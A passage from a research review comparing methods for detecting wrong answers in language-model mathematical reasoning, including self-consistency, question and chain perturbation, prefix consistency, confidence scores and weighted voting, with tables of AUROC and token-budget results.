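| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 | 21.4 → 15.0 | 18.6 → 11.4 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If the mode had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of all ten going in this direction would be 1 in 1,024. However, the comparisons are not independent, because they come from only two sets of weights.

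Selection could have produced part of the increase. With reasoning on, the models fail on fewer problems, and the problems they still fail may have an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before the restriction. Individual results are still uncertain, since the restricted mathematics comparisons contain only 12 to 28 problems each and none of their confidence intervals excludes zero.

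Even after the increase, the index was low on AIME. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched only 19% to 26% of the time. Most wrong answers to these problems are therefore not stable under resampling, unlike those on multiple-choice questions, where a model has only a few wrong options to choose from.

With reasoning, wrong answers agree more often, but far fewer problems have mostly wrong traces. Majority voting almost always succeeds when at least half of the traces are right, so how the wrong answers are distributed matters only on these mostly wrong problems. The last two columns of the table show that their share fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

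The two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy. Voting over eight traces on MATH-500 captured 25.0% of the remaining possible improvement for four reasoning models and 24.9% for four others. However, agreement was slightly worse at detecting errors with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on lowered its AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.952 to 0.918 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.956 to 0.939 for Qwen3-32B. Weighting the votes by confidence did not recover the loss.

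More samples can't remove this kind of agreement if the model tends to give one particular wrong answer to the question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested that explanation on GPQA and AIME. They used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, simulated independent samples at those rates, and compared the result with agreement in the other runs. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement in runs with a wrong majority. For the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Repeated samples therefore behave much like independent draws from a fixed distribution of answers, and taking more of them only gives a better estimate of that distribution.

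### Errors that survive changes to the question

The results so far come mainly from repeatedly sampling responses to the same question. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) instead measured how many errors remain stable when the question changes. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 financial questions from each of four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions for professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables.

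Another model changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrasing it, translating it, adding irrelevant text and reordering the options, with three variants of each kind. The consistency score measured how well the original answer matched the answers to the three variants, and answers that scored at least 0.8 passed. The table shows the counts.

| | passes | fails (flagged) |
|---|---|---|
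| right (21,156) | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| wrong (2,014) | 1,213 | 801 |

The consistency check caught 40% of wrong answers, missed the other 60%, and flagged 7% of right ones. The error rate fell from 8.7% before the check to 5.8% among the answers it accepted.

FinQA, the closest of the four datasets to mathematical word problems, had the highest pass rate for wrong answers, at 83% (271 of 327), compared with 48% to 60% on the exam questions. Some of the 271 may be right answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key, which also produce stable "errors".

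Two further results that Zhang and colleagues take as signs of a deep-seated problem partly reflect how they calculated the score. One is that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 hardly reduced the number of stable errors. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to its maximum. With four answers, the score is 1 if all agree and 0.59 if three agree. No other score is possible between these two, so all thresholds from 0.6 to 1 are equivalent.

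They also report that all the answers were identical in 77.7% of the errors that passed. Under the same formula, a multiple-choice error can pass only if its answers are identical. The answers differed in 271 of the errors that passed, which is also the number of FinQA errors that passed. The 77.7% is therefore probably just the share of passing errors that came from multiple-choice questions rather than calculations, whose answers can differ slightly in form or rounding.

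Their data also weaken the case for checking answers with a second model. If the two models' errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 combinations of question and type of change. They were both wrong on 282, and both passed the consistency check on 159 of those. If they made about equally many errors, the expected count of 45 implies around 440 each, so roughly two-thirds of one model's errors were on items that the other also got wrong. That is far more overlap than Tan and colleagues found, although the models, subjects and definitions differ. A second model can still expose a shared failure if it gives a different wrong answer.

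### Changing a number in the question

A paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged, but a detector can also change a number in the question and predict the new answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tests this on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B-chat. A program turns the trace's equations into a formula, replaces one of the numbers from the question, and calculates the answer that the trace's method would give. The model then answers the changed question, and the detector compares the model's answer with the calculated one.

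In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, subtracted 3 and 4 to get 41, and answered $82. Every equation is true, but the first step makes no sense. When the price changed to $5, its original formula gave $205, but the model answered $450, so it had not followed the same wrong method again.

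This check targets errors of understanding, which don't produce a false equation. Of the wrong traces it could test, it rejected 157 of the 185 with a misread question and 140 of the 180 with a wrong plan. But it also rejected 45.5% of right traces, because the model solved only 28.6% of the changed questions. In many of the mismatches, including Janet's, the model answered the changed question incorrectly.

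The high detection rate therefore depends partly on a weak model making different mistakes each time. If a stronger model applied the "cancelling" rule to a $120 shirt, the formula's prediction and the model's answer would both be $120, and the wrong method would pass. Hegde describes the same limitation, and 40 of the 180 traces with a wrong plan passed. The study doesn't compare the check with self-consistency on the same traces, so it is unclear how many of the rejected errors would have recurred in fresh samples.

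### Does perturbation expose errors that resampling misses?

A direct test would start with answers on which many fresh samples agree, some right and some wrong. Researchers would then perturb the reasoning or the question and count how many answers of each kind changed. If the wrong answers changed more often, perturbation would help detect errors that agreement between samples misses. None of the studies discussed here reports this test for mathematics. The reproduction rates from Iwase and colleagues can't replace it because they leave out problems that a model always got wrong.

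The financial study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova allows a rough comparison between resampling and changing the question. One of its ten changes varied only the instructions for reasoning, which is close to resampling. For Claude Opus 4.5, 5.0% of all answers were both wrong and consistent under this change, compared with 6.4% under paraphrasing and 4.3% under translation. For GPT 5.5, the figures were 4.9%, 5.3% and 4.0%. Paraphrasing therefore exposed no more of the stable errors than varying the instructions did, while translation may have exposed slightly more. The counts imply that the changes did not all cover the same questions, so differences of about a point may mean little.

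Other evidence suggests that changing the question alters some answers that resampling doesn't. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested changes to medical questions in 24 combinations of change, task and model. In 14 of them, the answers shifted by more than repeated sampling could explain. In 12 of those 14, however, the shift was no larger than the effect of a harmless rewording. Rewording alone can therefore change answers beyond ordinary sampling variation, but this doesn't show that wrong answers change more than right ones.

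In Ding's experiments, majority accuracy on GPQA fell from 50% to 29% when the order of the options changed, so some of the agreement between fresh samples had reflected an option's position rather than its content. Reordering exposed that dependence, but it also turned right answers into wrong ones, and it can't be used on free-form mathematics problems, which have no options to reorder.

Participants in Ding's study also wrote their own prompts, and some stable errors survived the changes in wording. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who ran the question. On AIME, Zhang, Tang and colleagues found a gap between simulated and real agreement. They can't confirm the cause, because the GPT-4.1 runs also differed from the open-model runs in other ways, but different prompts could have led to different common wrong answers. If so, rewording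 the prompt might expose some stable errors in mathematics.

Perturbing the written reasoning seems less likely to change a stable answer than perturbing the question. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) compared the two on four sets of science and commonsense questions. Even at the lowest strength, changes to the question often altered more than 20% of answers, while changes to the chain altered very few. This fits the shirt example, where the model is unlikely to drop the false rule because the chain already contains it.

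Breaking the question into parts is a larger change. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, compared a model's direct answer with the answer it reached by solving two smaller questions. In the shirt problem, the model would first calculate the price after the rise and then take 25% off $100, so it would have no obvious point at which to apply the cancelling rule. Across 12 models and four question-answering datasets, adding this comparison to agreement among three samples raised AUROC by 0.092 to 0.164. The combination took about six model calls instead of three, but it also beat agreement among ten samples, though by a smaller margin.

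That is the clearest sign that a different route to the answer can reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. But most of these questions required linking facts, and people had written the decompositions in advance. Bottman and colleagues also tested five reasoning models using smaller questions taken from the models' own chains. The combination did better than three samples in all 16 of these tests, though four of the differences could have been due to chance. If a chain misreads the problem, its smaller questions may contain the same misreading.

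## Checking whether a detector reads the reasoning at all

A detector can separate right answers from wrong ones without using the reasoning. Suppose a model writes about 300 words when it solves a problem and about 900 when it gets stuck. A detector that only counts words would do well on these traces. It would fail if users asked for short answers, or if the problems changed and correct solutions were also long, even if the reasoning were just as good.

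### Length and format

In Althoubi's experiments, output length alone gave an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500, depending on the model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that simple length statistics often match or beat more elaborate detectors of false statements.

Length can also affect scores that seem unrelated to it. Counting expressions of doubt such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but longer traces can contain more of these words. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that could be predicted from length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance.

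Answer stability may have the same problem. Prefix consistency discards the last quarter of a trace, which is 1,000 tokens if the trace has 4,000 but 5,000 if it has 20,000. Rewriting a longer ending gives the model more chances to reach a different answer. If wrong traces are longer, their answers may change more often for that reason alone.

Format can also reveal whether an answer is wrong. A trace that ran out of tokens may have no answer line and will usually count as wrong, so a detector could score well by checking for that line. Garcia's experiments with edited solutions showed that a stated answer in the last line can outweigh all the steps before it.

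### Replacing or removing the final answer

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, test detectors on a simple principle. If a detector evaluates the reasoning, a change that leaves the reasoning intact should not destroy its ability to separate right traces from wrong ones. They make two such changes:

- FORCE replaces the final answer of every trace with the right answer, in a standard format.
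- REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer, such as a line that begins "Final Answer:".

Each trace keeps its original label. If the reasoning in a trace leads to a price of $80 for the shirt from the previous section, FORCE makes the trace end in $75, but the trace is still labeled wrong.

Zollicoffer and colleagues sampled ten traces per question from five models. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, an object-tracking task and a set of cause-and-effect problems. They tested seven existing detectors, all of which compare the sampled traces with each other, and their own detector, TRACT. The table shows AUROC on MATH-500, averaged over the five models.

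| Detector | What it measures | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | identical answers | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Semantic negentropy | spread of meanings, as in semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| RACE | agreement in reasoning and answers, and the fit between them | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | spread of text embeddings | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore consistency | word-by-word similarity | 0.62 | 0.64 |
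| Non-contradiction | contradictions between traces | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity | similarity of text embeddings | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| TRACT | wording and step lengths | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Under FORCE, all ten traces give the same answer, so the first two detectors give every question the same score and get exactly 0.5. Neither was designed to check the steps, so this result doesn't reveal a hidden defect.

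The results for RACE are more surprising because it was designed to evaluate the reasoning as well as the answer. With Gemma-3-27B on GPQA Diamond, it had an AUROC of 0.243 under FORCE and 0.590 under REMOVE, so changing how the answer line was treated was enough to reverse its ranking of right and wrong cases. When Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed GPQA Diamond traces one step at a time, the scores from RACE and exact-match repetition changed most when the final answer appeared.

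The three detectors that compare whole texts for similarity or contradictions gave nearly the same results in both conditions on MATH-500. But ten traces can have similar wording even if their steps are wrong, so this doesn't show that these detectors check the logic. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

TRACT counts question marks, steps, words per step and expressions of doubt, and measures how much vocabulary the traces share. It ignores answer lines by design, so it should pass both tests almost automatically, even though several of its features could reflect trace length. Its average AUROC on unmodified MATH-500 traces was 0.79, but for GPT-OSS-120B it fell from 0.81 to about 0.70 in both tests.

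None of the eight detectors reruns the model from an altered chain, so these results don't directly apply to perturbation methods. FORCE would overstate how well prefix consistency works. The detector would compare each regenerated answer with the correct answer FORCE supplied, so if the model gave its wrong answer again, that would count as a change. REMOVE is a fairer test if the experimenter deletes stated answers from the prefix before the model continues.

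### Shuffling the steps behind a confidence score

The opposite test is to damage the reasoning and see whether the score gets worse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, did this with three confidence scores: self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy. A model wrote ten traces per question, and each score selected one. They then shuffled the sentences in each trace, recalculated the scores, and checked whether the trace now selected had originally reached the right answer. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct on MATH-500 before and after shuffling.

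| Score | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 97.6 → 98.2 | 52.2 → 46.2 | 46.6 → 42.4 |
| Average log-probability | 95.8 → 97.2 | 45.6 → 42.8 | 49.0 → 42.6 |
| Entropy | 95.6 → 90.6 | 46.6 → 42.6 | 45.2 → 43.8 |

Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mainly reflect fluent wording, and report an average loss of less than 1% across their disruptions. Their detailed results show larger losses in mathematics, where shuffling lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.2 on GSM8K. Still, two of the three scores selected slightly better answers for Qwen3-8B after shuffling, even though the text had lost its logical order.

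A small drop in accuracy after shuffling is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate random selection would be. Suppose a randomly chosen trace is right 95% of the time and the trace with the highest confidence is right 96% of the time. Accuracy would then fall by only one point even if shuffling removed all the information in the confidence score. The tables don't report the accuracy of random selection, which matters most for Qwen3-8B because it solves nearly every problem. Within-problem AUROC before and after shuffling would be more informative.

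Kim and Kim also tried other disruptions:

- Paraphrasing every sentence separately cost Qwen3-8B at most 0.2 points on MATH-500, or one problem in 500.
- Truncation had little effect either. Qwen3-8B's traces averaged about 22,000 characters, and keeping the first 5,000 to 10,000 was enough for competitive selection. (The paper gives these limits in tokens in some places and characters in others.)
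- Calculating self-certainty with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lowered average accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.5% to 62.4%.

In a fourth test, Kim and Kim scored each step with the earlier steps hidden. These results are less reliable, because the table lists Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K as 36%, compared with about 96% elsewhere in the paper. They also propose subtracting this score from the ordinary score to isolate what the connections between steps contribute. They report that the resulting score improves selection, but in their table it does slightly worse than self-certainty on all five benchmarks.

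High confidence is therefore weak evidence that each step follows from the previous ones. The same could be true of methods that add noise and measure token probabilities along an existing trace, such as TokUR, but Kim and Kim didn't test them. Prefix consistency has the model write new reasoning from the old text, so the order of the steps may matter more. Shuffling the prefix before regenerating the ending would test this. If right answers still returned more often than wrong ones by the same margin, the margin would not depend on step order.

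### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Even a detector that passed all these tests would only predict whether the answer is right, and a right answer can come from invalid reasoning. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are in two boxes that hold two pens each, and a model adds the number of boxes to the number of pens per box instead of multiplying them. It gets the correct answer, 4, but with three boxes the same method would give 5 instead of 6.

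Answer stability can't reveal this mistake because it depends only on the answers. The answer is 4 each time and stability is 1 whether every rerun adds or half of them multiply instead.

It's hard to measure how often this happens, because a program can't reliably check reasoning in ordinary language. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a set of artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. The table shows how many right answers came with an invalid trace.

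| Operations | Right answers | With an invalid trace | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6 |

At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces (384) had the correct format and arithmetic, but almost all of these used the wrong quantity in some step. In one of Puduppully and colleagues' examples, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that needs the number of glands per manatee could use the number of manatees without changing the result. Such coincidences explain most of the cases where a trace used a wrong quantity but still reached the right answer. In most of the other cases, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

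These shares would probably be lower in ordinary mathematics. In iGSM, every result is a remainder after division by 23, so equal values and zeros are common. The checker could not read 352 of the 750 invalid traces. Counting only the 384 invalid traces with correct format and arithmetic lowers their share of right answers from 31.6% to 16%.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on solutions copied from unrelated problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, although none of its traces was valid. Most of its correct answers were on short problems, and its accuracy on problems with 15 operations was only 20%. A correct answer to a short problem is therefore not evidence that the written steps address that problem.

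Larger models make this kind of mistake too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models at the time on 32 mathematics questions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers chose questions on which a baseline model's right answers all had unsound reasoning, so the rates on typical questions are probably lower.

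Many errors in the reasoning don't undermine the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained a reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model had repaired it. Seven had errors in side claims, and another seven had slips that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer.

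### Changing the question to break the explanation

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for cases in which the answer stays right but the reasoning goes wrong. Their method, MATCHA, has the model state its answer first and then explain it. MATCHA inserts random tokens into the question, equal to about a fifth of the question's length, and replaces some of them. It uses gradients to choose replacements that disturb the explanation as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. GPT-3.5 then judges whether the new explanation is correct.

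The table shows what happened to answers on GSM8K that were right before the change, in per cent.

| | Right, sound explanation | Right, faulty explanation | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.0 | 14.7 | 46.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 17.9 | 59.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 13.8 | 12.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.5 | 4.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 28.3 | 9.1 | 62.6 |

A detector that compared answers before and after the change would accept everything in the first two columns, including the faulty explanations. It would also flag everything in the last column, even though all the original answers were right.

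The middle column is uncertain because the judge agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time. Some of the changes also altered the problem itself as well as distracting the model. In one problem, a man buys 48 doughnuts in 4 equal boxes, and MATCHA inserted a word between the digits of 48. Mistral-7B still gave the right answer, 12, but explained that 4 boxes of 4 make 16 doughnuts and that 16 / 4 is 12. Even so, human reviewers judged that 94% of the changed GSM8K questions they checked kept their meaning.

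MATCHA also provides limited evidence about chains of thought because its models answered before explaining, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. The models did poorly in this format, with only 10% to 25% of GSM8K answers right before any change. The study shows that a model can attach a faulty explanation to a right answer, but not how often a chain written before the answer is faulty in the same way.

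### Controls for testing a perturbation detector

A test of a perturbation detector should first hide stated answers, since changing how the answer line was handled was enough to reverse RACE's ranking. Deleting the last line may not be enough. On MATH-500, semantic negentropy still had an AUROC of 0.80 for Nemotron-30B under REMOVE, possibly because the answer also appeared earlier in the traces. The experimenter should therefore search all the text the model will see in the rerun for the answer.

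The right and wrong traces should also have similar lengths. Otherwise the detector may measure only length, as the count of expressions of doubt did. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports length-controlled results for its confidence score alongside the ordinary ones. For prefix consistency, the experimenter could also regenerate the same number of tokens from every trace. Althoubi recommends reporting the AUROC of length alone whenever reporting the AUROC of a new score.

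A detector needs harmless edits as a baseline because almost any change can affect a model. In the MATCHA study, inserting random tokens produced right answers with faulty explanations in 10.0% of cases for Llama-3-8B, compared with 14.7% for the full method, which chooses the tokens carefully. Most of the effect didn't depend on that choice. A detector that inserts a mistake into a chain should be compared with one that makes a neutral edit of the same size in the same place, and with one that reruns the model without any edit. If all three separate right from wrong answers equally well, the inserted mistake adds nothing.

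Finally, the test should include types of problem that the experimenter didn't use to choose the noise level, cut point or threshold. When Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to four other benchmarks, the AUROC for length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220. A combination of six signals, fitted on MATH-500, beat simple agreement between samples by 0.012 on average across all five benchmarks, but had no advantage on the four it wasn't fitted on. The held-out types should include longer problems, because the traces in iGSM became much less reliable beyond the lengths used in training.

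## Comparison with self-consistency and confidence scores on mathematics benchmarks

Two groups have each compared a detector of this kind with many other methods. Iwase and colleagues tested prefix consistency, which regenerates the last quarter of a trace and checks whether the answer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested ARS, which learns in advance how answers change under noise and then scores a single trace. Their AUROCs are not comparable because Iwase and colleagues compared traces within each problem, while Zhang and colleagues pooled answers to different questions.

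### Right and wrong traces for the same problem

The table shows the within-problem AUROCs that Iwase and colleagues measured on the three mathematics benchmarks. It leaves out the version of DeepConf that scores the weakest windows of a trace, which was never the best.

| Model | Benchmark | Prefix consistency | DeepConf tail | P(True) | Self-certainty | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
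| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 0.698 | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.664 | 0.552 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 0.669 | 0.703 | 0.551 | 0.641 | 0.505 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Brumo | 0.636 | 0.606 | 0.527 | 0.549 | 0.436 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT | 0.743 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.570 | 0.574 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME | 0.726 | 0.645 | 0.592 | 0.560 | 0.561 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Brumo | 0.719 | 0.557 | 0.583 | 0.484 | 0.511 |
| Nemotron3-30B | HMMT | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.532 | 0.414 | 0.489 |
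| Nemotron3-30B | AIME | 0.682 | 0.465 | 0.578 | 0.520 | 0.606 |
| Nemotron3-30B | Brumo | 0.801 | 0.755 | 0.564 | 0.655 | 0.532 |
| Nemotron2-9B | HMMT | 0.648 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.605 | 0.563 |
| Nemotron2-9B | AIME | 0.631 | 0.665 | 0.724 | 0.537 | 0.584 |
| Nemotron2-9B | Brumo | 0.633 | 0.641 | 0.708 | 0.580 | 0.548 |
| Ministral3-14B | HMMT | 0.712 | 0.404 | 0.454 | 0.359 | 0.525 |
| Ministral3-14B | AIME | 0.756 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.408 | 0.525 |
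| Ministral3-14B | Brumo | 0.759 | 0.358 | 0.477 | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 pairings of a model with a mathematics benchmark, and in 15 of 20 when FrontierScience-Olympiad is included. DeepConf tail, which scores the last 2,048 tokens, beat it for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT and AIME. P(True) beat it for Nemotron2-9B on AIME, Brumo and FrontierScience-Olympiad (0.620 against 0.537). Across the 15 mathematics pairings, mean AUROC was 0.70 for prefix consistency, 0.59 for DeepConf tail and 0.57 for P(True).

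Small leads in the table are weak evidence because each figure averages only 17 to 26 problems, those with both right and wrong traces. Prefix consistency's lead of 0.013 over P(True) for Nemotron2-9B on HMMT could easily be due to chance. The choice of grader matters less. When Iwase and colleagues regraded 12 pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6, prefix consistency still beat the best alternative in the same nine and trailed it in the same three.

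With Ministral3-14B, the scores that use token probabilities fell well below 0.5, so traces in which the model was more confident were more often wrong. Reversing such a score would make it useful. On Brumo, self-certainty would rise from 0.342 to 0.658, still below prefix consistency's 0.759. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, reversed self-certainty would reach 0.682, above prefix consistency's 0.652.

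But a user needs questions with known answers to find out that a score should be reversed, and the right direction can change even within one model. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. Prefix consistency had the same direction in all 20 pairings.

The AUROC comparison does not account for the computation each method requires. Regenerating a quarter of each trace should increase the number of tokens by about 25%, but the measured increase was 25–34% for four of the models and 49–60% for Ministral3-14B. DeepConf and self-certainty need no extra tokens.

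### ARS and its rivals

The table shows pooled AUROC from the ARS experiments, with one answer per question. "DeepSeek" means DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. TSV steers a model's hidden states to separate true answers from false ones, and G-Detector is a graph-based detector for reasoning models. Both learn from answers labeled right or wrong.

| Detector | Samples several answers | Trains on correctness labels | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH-500 |
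|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | no | no | 0.608 | 0.516 | 0.585 | 0.410 |
| Stated confidence | no | no | 0.433 | 0.239 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| Semantic entropy | yes | no | 0.725 | 0.561 | 0.620 | 0.436 |
| RACE | yes | no | 0.726 | 0.630 | 0.686 | 0.536 |
| G-Detector | no | yes | 0.838 | 0.577 | 0.704 | 0.645 |
| TSV | no | yes | 0.832 | 0.631 | 0.783 | 0.632 |
| ARS with CCS | no | no | 0.904 | 0.787 | 0.747 | 0.864 |
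| ARS with a supervised probe | no | yes | 0.899 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.800 |

On Qwen3-8B, ARS with CCS scored 0.904 on GSM8K and 0.787 on MATH-500, compared with 0.725 and 0.561 for semantic entropy. It also beat both detectors trained on correctness labels. The exception in the table is the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where TSV scored 0.783, compared with 0.776 for ARS with a probe and 0.747 for the label-free version.

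Zhang and colleagues also tested two 14-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, using the supervised probe. ARS scored 0.847 on Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.806 for TSV, and 0.797 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, compared with 0.715 for TSV.

Some competing methods look much weaker in the ARS comparison than in other studies. In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, agreement among eight traces had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500. Semantic entropy, which also measures agreement, scored only 0.561 for the same model and benchmark in the ARS comparison. Output length alone had an AUROC of at least 0.838 for every model Althoubi tested, which is higher than the 0.787 for ARS.

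Stated confidence shows a similar discrepancy, scoring 0.433 on GSM8K in the ARS comparison but 0.67 to 0.70 when Del and colleagues tested three other reasoning models on that benchmark. This comparison also omits the leading rival on MATH-500, EigenScore without shaping, which reached 0.814 on Qwen3-8B.

Differences in method could explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to answer concisely and had another language model grade the answers, while Althoubi graded answers by exact match. The ARS figures for MATH-500 also come from only 125 test questions. Althoubi's four reasoning models got about 95% of MATH-500 right from a single trace. If Qwen3-8B did as well in the ARS experiments, it made only about six errors, and the AUROC would have a standard error of around 0.1. ARS may still be better than semantic entropy, but its 23-point lead is not a reliable estimate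 of the difference.

### Voting with the same number of tokens

Self-consistency is missing from the within-problem AUROC table above, but Iwase and colleagues compared it directly with prefix consistency as a way to choose an answer. They gave every method the same limit on generated tokens per problem, counting the tokens in regenerated endings but not the computation of token probabilities. For each method, they repeatedly drew traces from the stored pool until the method reached its limit, and measured how often it chose the right answer.

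The accuracy of majority voting rises to a plateau as traces are added. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to cover 99% of the distance from single-trace accuracy to that plateau. For Ministral3-14B on AIME, a single trace is right 34.5% of the time and the plateau is 57.6%, so the target is 57.4%. Majority voting needed 6.9 million tokens per problem to reach it, and prefix consistency needed about a twentieth as many.

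PC-cubic counts an answer that changed as one eighth of a vote, and PC-quadratic counts it as one quarter. Over all 20 pairings, PC-cubic reached the target with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting, and 21 times fewer at best. The table shows results for PC-quadratic on AIME. The last two columns give token use as a multiple of majority voting's, so lower is better. Adaptive consistency is ordinary majority voting that stops sampling once the leading answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up.

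| Model | One trace (%) | Plateau (%) | Tokens for majority voting | PC-quadratic | Adaptive consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9 | 90.0 | 189,000 | 0.53 | 2.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.2 | 90.0 | 2.1 million | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 90.2 | 96.7 | 1.2 million | 1.44 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 56.9 | 73.3 | 1.1 million | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Ministral3-14B | 34.5 | 57.6 | 6.9 million | 0.05 | 0.49 |

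For Nemotron3-30B, prefix consistency needed more tokens than majority voting. A single trace is right 90.2% of the time, and voting adds only 6.5 points, or about two problems out of 30. On most of the other problems the right answer already wins the vote, so giving less weight to wrong answers changes nothing. The method still has to generate a new ending for every trace. If a trace takes 20,000 tokens, a budget of 1 million tokens is enough for 50 ordinary traces, but only 40 with regenerated endings. On AIME, this model's new endings were also less accurate than the originals.

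Adaptive consistency suits this situation better because it stops early when the traces agree. It reached the target for Nemotron3-30B with about a fifth of the tokens. Iwase and colleagues suggest combining its stopping rule with their voting weights but leave that to future work.

Prefix consistency saved no tokens for Nemotron2-9B on AIME, even though voting adds 16 points to the model's accuracy. This model has the smallest gap on AIME between the return rates of right and wrong answers (26 points), so the weights do little to separate them. With the same model on Brumo, PC-cubic needed 1.34 times as many tokens as majority voting.

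The savings also depend on the target, because accuracy rises so slowly near the plateau that a small difference in accuracy corresponds to many tokens. For PC-quadratic, the median saving over the 20 pairings is a factor of 3.7 at the 99% target but only 1.4 when the target is 75% of the way to the plateau. Some estimates are also very uncertain. For GPT-OSS-20B on Brumo, PC-quadratic needed 0.12 times as many tokens as majority voting, with a margin of error of 0.29.

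The gains in accuracy at a fixed budget are modest for most models. With 1 million tokens per problem, PC-quadratic changed accuracy on AIME by between −0.3 and +2.1 points for four of the models and by +6.0 points for Ministral3-14B. On HMMT the gains ranged from 0 to 2.5 points. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 3.0 on HMMT, so the largest gain on HMMT is less than one problem. (Fractions of a problem are possible because the accuracies are averages over many random draws of traces.)

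These gains must come from the way prefix consistency weights the answers, not from finding additional right ones. Iwase and colleagues calculated how often an ideal selector would succeed if it picked the right answer whenever at least one trace contained it. At the same budget, this selector did almost equally well with or without the regenerated endings.

### The test of 280 weighted votes

Althoubi reached a much more negative conclusion about weighted voting in September 2026. The study tested eight configurations of open models: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning both on and off, two Olmo reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI, and two Gemma models from Google. Each configuration generated eight traces for every problem in MATH-500, AIME, AMC, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

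Althoubi tried seven ways to weight the votes. Six used a signal from one of these groups, and the seventh used a fitted combination of all six:

- a probe of the hidden states or the model's check of its own answer
- token entropy
- log-probability
- trace length
- agreement among the traces
- expressions of doubt

No weighting was significantly better than plain majority voting after correction for multiple tests. Althoubi compared seven weightings with majority voting across eight models and five benchmarks, making 280 comparisons, and applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For any comparison to be significant, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/280, or about 0.0002, but it was 0.0161. Even before the correction, only five comparisons reached p < 0.05, while about 14 would be expected to do so by chance if none of the weightings had any effect.

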